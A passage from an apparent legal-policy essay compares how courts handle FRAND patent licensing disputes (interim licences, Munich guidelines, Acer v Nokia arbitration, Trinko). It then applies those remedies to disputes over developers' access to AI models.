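German courts and the Unified Patent Court have mostly judged how the parties negotiated, and the threat of an injunction pushes an unwilling implementer to settle. English courts set a price for the licence. An article by Justus Kapischke, summarised in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Kapischke on Interim Licenses and AILIs* (2026), explains why the two systems undermine each other. An English interim licence removes the threat that the German approach depends on, while a German injunction can force a settlement before an English court has set a price.

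The conflict escalated when Amazon asked an English court to set terms for InterDigital's video patents. In autumn 2025 the Munich court and the UPC's Mannheim division both issued anti-interim-licence injunctions, which forbade Amazon to seek an interim licence in England. The Munich judges objected that an English court could provisionally license a global portfolio on the basis of a single UK patent, according to the March 2026 edition of *FRAND Quarterly*, a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The Mannheim division threatened Amazon with a penalty of €50 million per breach and up to €500,000 a day. It thought its order could also cover a final English ruling if that ruling penalised InterDigital for enforcing its patents in the UPC.

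Meade had meanwhile forbidden InterDigital to obstruct Amazon's English claim for final terms. The Mannheim judges notified the European Commission of their orders (Osborne Clarke, *The InterDigital and Amazon SEP saga heats up*, 2026). In a preliminary opinion on appeal, the UPC's judges wondered whether an English declaration that a patent owner was "unwilling" might in practice be an anti-suit injunction (Bristows, *Rapid reaction Amazon v InterDigital at the UPC Court of Appeal*). InterDigital and Amazon eventually agreed a licence, dropped their lawsuits and left the final terms to binding arbitration (Telecompaper, *InterDigital and Amazon agree to resolve pending patent litigation*).

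Kapischke doubts that interim licences are as coercive as the two courts assumed, because they do not force an owner to accept the implementer's choice of court. Comparative Patent Remedies adds that once courts start issuing such orders, it is very hard to tell which one interfered first. The German objection is stronger against a declaration that ties the owner to an English ruling than against Birss's neutral version, which any court could use.

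### Munich's own rules

The Munich court also requires an implementer to make a first payment in advance, based on its own offer, according to CMS's *FRAND Willingness in Munich*. If the parties are negotiating a worldwide licence, the payment must cover worldwide sales. The implementer must also provide security that reflects the owner's last offer before the judges will fully examine whether that offer is FRAND. For 10 million devices, with the figures from the Nokia case, the implementer would pay $300,000 and provide security for about $7 million. Nokia would receive much less cash than under the English mid-point, but it could still win an injunction.

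On 13 August 2026 the Munich Regional Court's 7th Civil Chamber published 67 pages of FRAND guidelines. The chamber decides most German SEP cases, according to Boehmert & Boehmert's *New FRAND Guidelines of the 7th Civil Chamber* (2026). Klos (2026) reports in *New FRAND guidelines* that the guidelines use the top-down method to check rates and presume that Chinese portfolios are inflated. They also give benchmark values for 5G, Wi-Fi and streaming. In *Munich Regional Court publishes new FRAND guidelines* (2026), Noerr considers them friendly to patent holders but expects them to make the chamber's decisions more predictable.

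Published figures let companies estimate a result before anyone sues, but they also show how provisional the earlier results were. According to the November edition of WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), the judges concluded in the guidelines that they should have cut the value of ZTE's portfolio by 15% because Chinese state incentives encourage patent filings. That cut would lower the ceiling for an acceptable offer in the court's April calculation from $798.6 million to about $657 million. The chamber had granted ZTE an injunction against Samsung under the higher ceiling.

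### Arbitration at the patent owner's choice

Arbitration avoids the contest between courts because one tribunal can set worldwide terms, and courts in most countries will enforce its award under the New York Convention. Lawyers had long assumed that both sides must agree to arbitrate. The English Court of Appeal changed the effect of that requirement on 12 May 2026, in *Acer Incorporated & Anor v Nokia Technologies Oy*.

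The computer makers Acer and ASUS needed a licence to Nokia's video patents. Nokia sued them in Germany, the United States, Brazil, India and the Unified Patent Court, and Acer and ASUS asked the English courts to set worldwide terms. Nokia then offered them an immediate licence at a provisional price, with arbitrators to decide the final terms. The trial judge thought this was only an offer to arbitrate, which Acer and ASUS were free to decline.

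Arnold disagreed, "after some hesitation". He reasoned that an independent tribunal would arrive at FRAND terms, so Nokia fulfilled its promise by offering a licence on those terms. When several sets of terms are FRAND, the patent owner may choose among them. Acer and ASUS could still refuse, but they would then be unwilling licensees and could not ask an English court to set different terms. The court halted their claims about seven weeks before trial was due to start.

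Nokia's offer let Acer and ASUS choose a neutral country for the arbitration. Each side would pick one of the three arbitrators, none of whom could come from either side's home country. Nokia also agreed to an early exchange of comparable licences and a public summary of the tribunal's main principles. Arnold wanted the tribunal to publish the award itself, with only the truly confidential parts removed.

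WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026) calls the decision controversial because it effectively compels a company to arbitrate against its will. Lord Justice Arnold was troubled by Nokia's inconsistency, because it had accepted the English courts in its dispute with Warner Bros. and Paramount. He attributed the inconsistency to an asymmetry in the system, in which a patent owner can sue for infringement and may insist on the FRAND terms that suit it best. The court left open whether an implementer could hold an unwilling patent owner to arbitration in the same way.

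### The EU's withdrawn regulation

In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation to create a public system instead. It would have set up an official register of SEPs, with experts checking samples for essentiality. Most disputes would have gone to a conciliator for up to nine months before either side could sue over FRAND terms. The conciliator would have recommended a price, but neither side would have had to accept it.

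The European Parliament adopted its version of the proposal in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. That November, members of the Parliament voted to take the Commission to court. According to WilmerHale, the Parliament argues that the Commission had no legitimate grounds for the withdrawal, did not explain it properly and ended a procedure that belonged to the legislators. A win for the Parliament would only return the proposal to the legislative process.

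Five large patent owners (Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm, Huawei and Sisvel) announced a voluntary alternative five days before the vote. They promised to offer mediation in disputes about connected devices and not to sue during the mediation, unless the other side has already sued. They will pay two thirds of the mediator's fees and may require the mediation to finish within six months. A mediator cannot impose a result, so mediation helps only when both sides want to settle.

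### Why delay costs a developer more

A patent can last 20 years, and a phone maker keeps selling phones while a court sets the royalty. If the court rules late, the phone maker pays arrears with interest, although English time limits now affect what it owes for old sales. A small patent owner may run out of money before the judgment, but its invention will still be in the standard.

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 by November. The English case between Samsung and ZTE took just over 16 months from claim to judgment, despite an expedited trial. A dispute over Fable 5 that began on launch day and moved as quickly would end in October 2027. Samsung waited three and a half months even for interim declarations, and the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling four months later.

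Suppose a developer loses access to its model and, with it, all its revenue. It has $900,000 in the bank and spends $150,000 a month, so it can last six months. If it wins its case after 16 months, a court can award its lost profits, but the money will go to a liquidator, and its customers will have moved elsewhere. A developer therefore needs a first decision within days, and that decision must cover the provider's new releases as well as the version in dispute.

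### Four designs for model disputes

The following designs adapt existing practice to models. No court or regulator uses them for this purpose.

| Design | Who would pay | Evidence to disclose | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued supply at a provisional price | The developer pays for its use in advance; the loser pays the legal costs | The contract, recent bills and the reason for the cut-off | The judge hears security evidence in private |
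| Fast arbitration | The provider pays two thirds of the tribunal's fees and the developer one third | Contracts with similar customers and any safety tests relied on | Only outside lawyers and experts see the contracts; the tribunal publishes its award without the secrets |
| Periodic audits with standard tests | The provider, through a fee to an independent body that appoints the auditor | Service records, queue priorities and internal accounts | Only the auditor sees the records, and publishes the results |
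| Regulator with reference terms | Large providers, through a levy | Costs and contracts from every large provider | A legal duty of confidentiality; the regulator publishes only its terms and method |

#### Continued supply

This design resembles the interim licence, but the mid-point between the two offers is a poor way to set the price. A provider that wanted a developer to leave could ask for $50 per million tokens. If the developer offered $6, the mid-point would be $28, and the supply order would be useless. The price in the existing contract is a better starting point, or the published list price if there is no contract. If a developer used 400 billion tokens at $8 per million during the dispute, it would pay $3.2 million. If the final price were $7, it would get $400,000 back.

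The court would have to order the provider to supply access, because the provider could ignore a declaration and leave the developer's product offline. The order should cover only the developer's past volume, because supplying more might force the provider to turn away other customers.

A judge who must rule within a week cannot assess how well a model finds security flaws, but can decide whether the provider's existing safeguards can contain the risk until the hearing. A contract-review company, for example, could regain access to the model with the security functions still blocked. If the provider has specific evidence that the customer committed fraud or attacked somebody, the suspension should stand.

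#### Fast arbitration

Arbitrators could decide a dispute over model access in perhaps 60 days, but only if the provider's promise already specified the rules, the evidence and a list of available arbitrators. Samsung and ZTE both offered to arbitrate but could not agree on terms.

The provider should not be free to choose the forum case by case, as Nokia did. Arnold justified that freedom partly by the patent owner's right to sue for infringement. A model provider can close a developer's account without suing, so the developer is the one that needs a tribunal.

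The two-thirds split in the table follows the patent owners' mediation pledge. If the tribunal cost $300,000, the developer would still owe $100,000, so small companies would need a cap. Besides providing transparency, publication matters because a provider takes part in every dispute over its models and learns from each award, while most developers appear only once. Meade raised a related concern in December 2025, when he rejected InterDigital's offer to arbitrate with Amazon. He thought a single, mostly private award can lack the authority of a published judgment.

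For safety disputes, the tribunal could include a model-testing specialist, who could run tests on the provider's own systems without taking any data away. That would make it better qualified than most judges. But it hears only the two companies, and a mistake could harm people who have no say in the case. It also cannot set aside a government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June.

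#### Periodic audits

Audits cost little per token when the provider spreads the expense over all its sales. An audit programme that cost $2 million a year would add a fifth of a cent to the cost of each million tokens if the provider processed 1,000 trillion tokens a year. The auditor would have to keep the test tasks secret and change them regularly, or the provider could prepare for them.

An auditor could check much of a provider's safety justification for restricting access. It could send the same restricted requests through the provider's own products and through outside accounts to see whether the rule applied equally. It could also test whether weaker models already had the capability the provider was withholding. But an auditor should not decide how much risk is acceptable to the public. An audit also cannot restore access within days, though a recent one would give a judge or arbitrator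 reliable evidence at the start of a dispute.

#### A regulator with reference terms

A regulator could publish standard terms before any dispute arose, and a developer could accept them without negotiating. Munich's guidelines do something similar for patents, though judges wrote them and they describe how one chamber will decide. A fixed price for model access would be out of date by the next release, so the terms should instead set a pricing method, such as the imputation test, as well as notice periods and the conditions for exemptions from safety rules.

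The terms would take a long time to write, as the rules for Google's search data did. After that, individual disputes would be much quicker to resolve, because the regulator would only have to decide whether the provider had followed the terms.

A regulator is also the best placed of the four to judge safety. It could employ model testers, receive classified information about threats and consider the risk to the public. It would be more exposed to political pressure than an arbitrator, so it should publish its reasons as far as security allows, and courts should be able to review them.

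### Courts as price regulators

In *Verizon v Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court set out the best-known objection to compelled supply. American telecoms law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A New York law firm that bought its service from one of them sued, arguing that Verizon broke antitrust law by filling rivals' orders slowly. The court rejected the claim. It warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and requires courts to act as "central planners" who set prices, quantities and other terms.

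FRAND litigation gives this objection some support, since one English court valued a licence for Apple at almost nine times the figure another had set for the same licence. Model access would be even harder to supervise than a patent licence. A judge who ordered permanent supply would have to settle rate limits, response times and the customer's right to each new version.

But in *Trinko*, Verizon had made no promise to the claimant, whereas a court that enforces a FRAND undertaking is holding a company to its own bargain, even if the court has to set the price. The justices also relied on the fact that a regulator had already dealt with Verizon's failures. That supports sending disputes to a specialist body rather than leaving customers without a remedy.

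A model cut-off may also differ from Verizon's case on the facts. Verizon had never voluntarily sold the service in question. The court contrasted Verizon with the ski company in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with a smaller rival and refused to sell it lift tickets even at the retail price. A provider that sells its model to the public and then refuses a paying competitor looks more like the ski company. However, the justices placed *Aspen* near the outer limit of antitrust liability, and a provider short of processors would have a better excuse for refusing.

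The objection is also weaker against some remedies than others. A judge can keep a developer supplied for 60 days at the price it already pays, without having to calculate anything. An order lasting years would need a new decision with almost every model release, which is work for a regulator.
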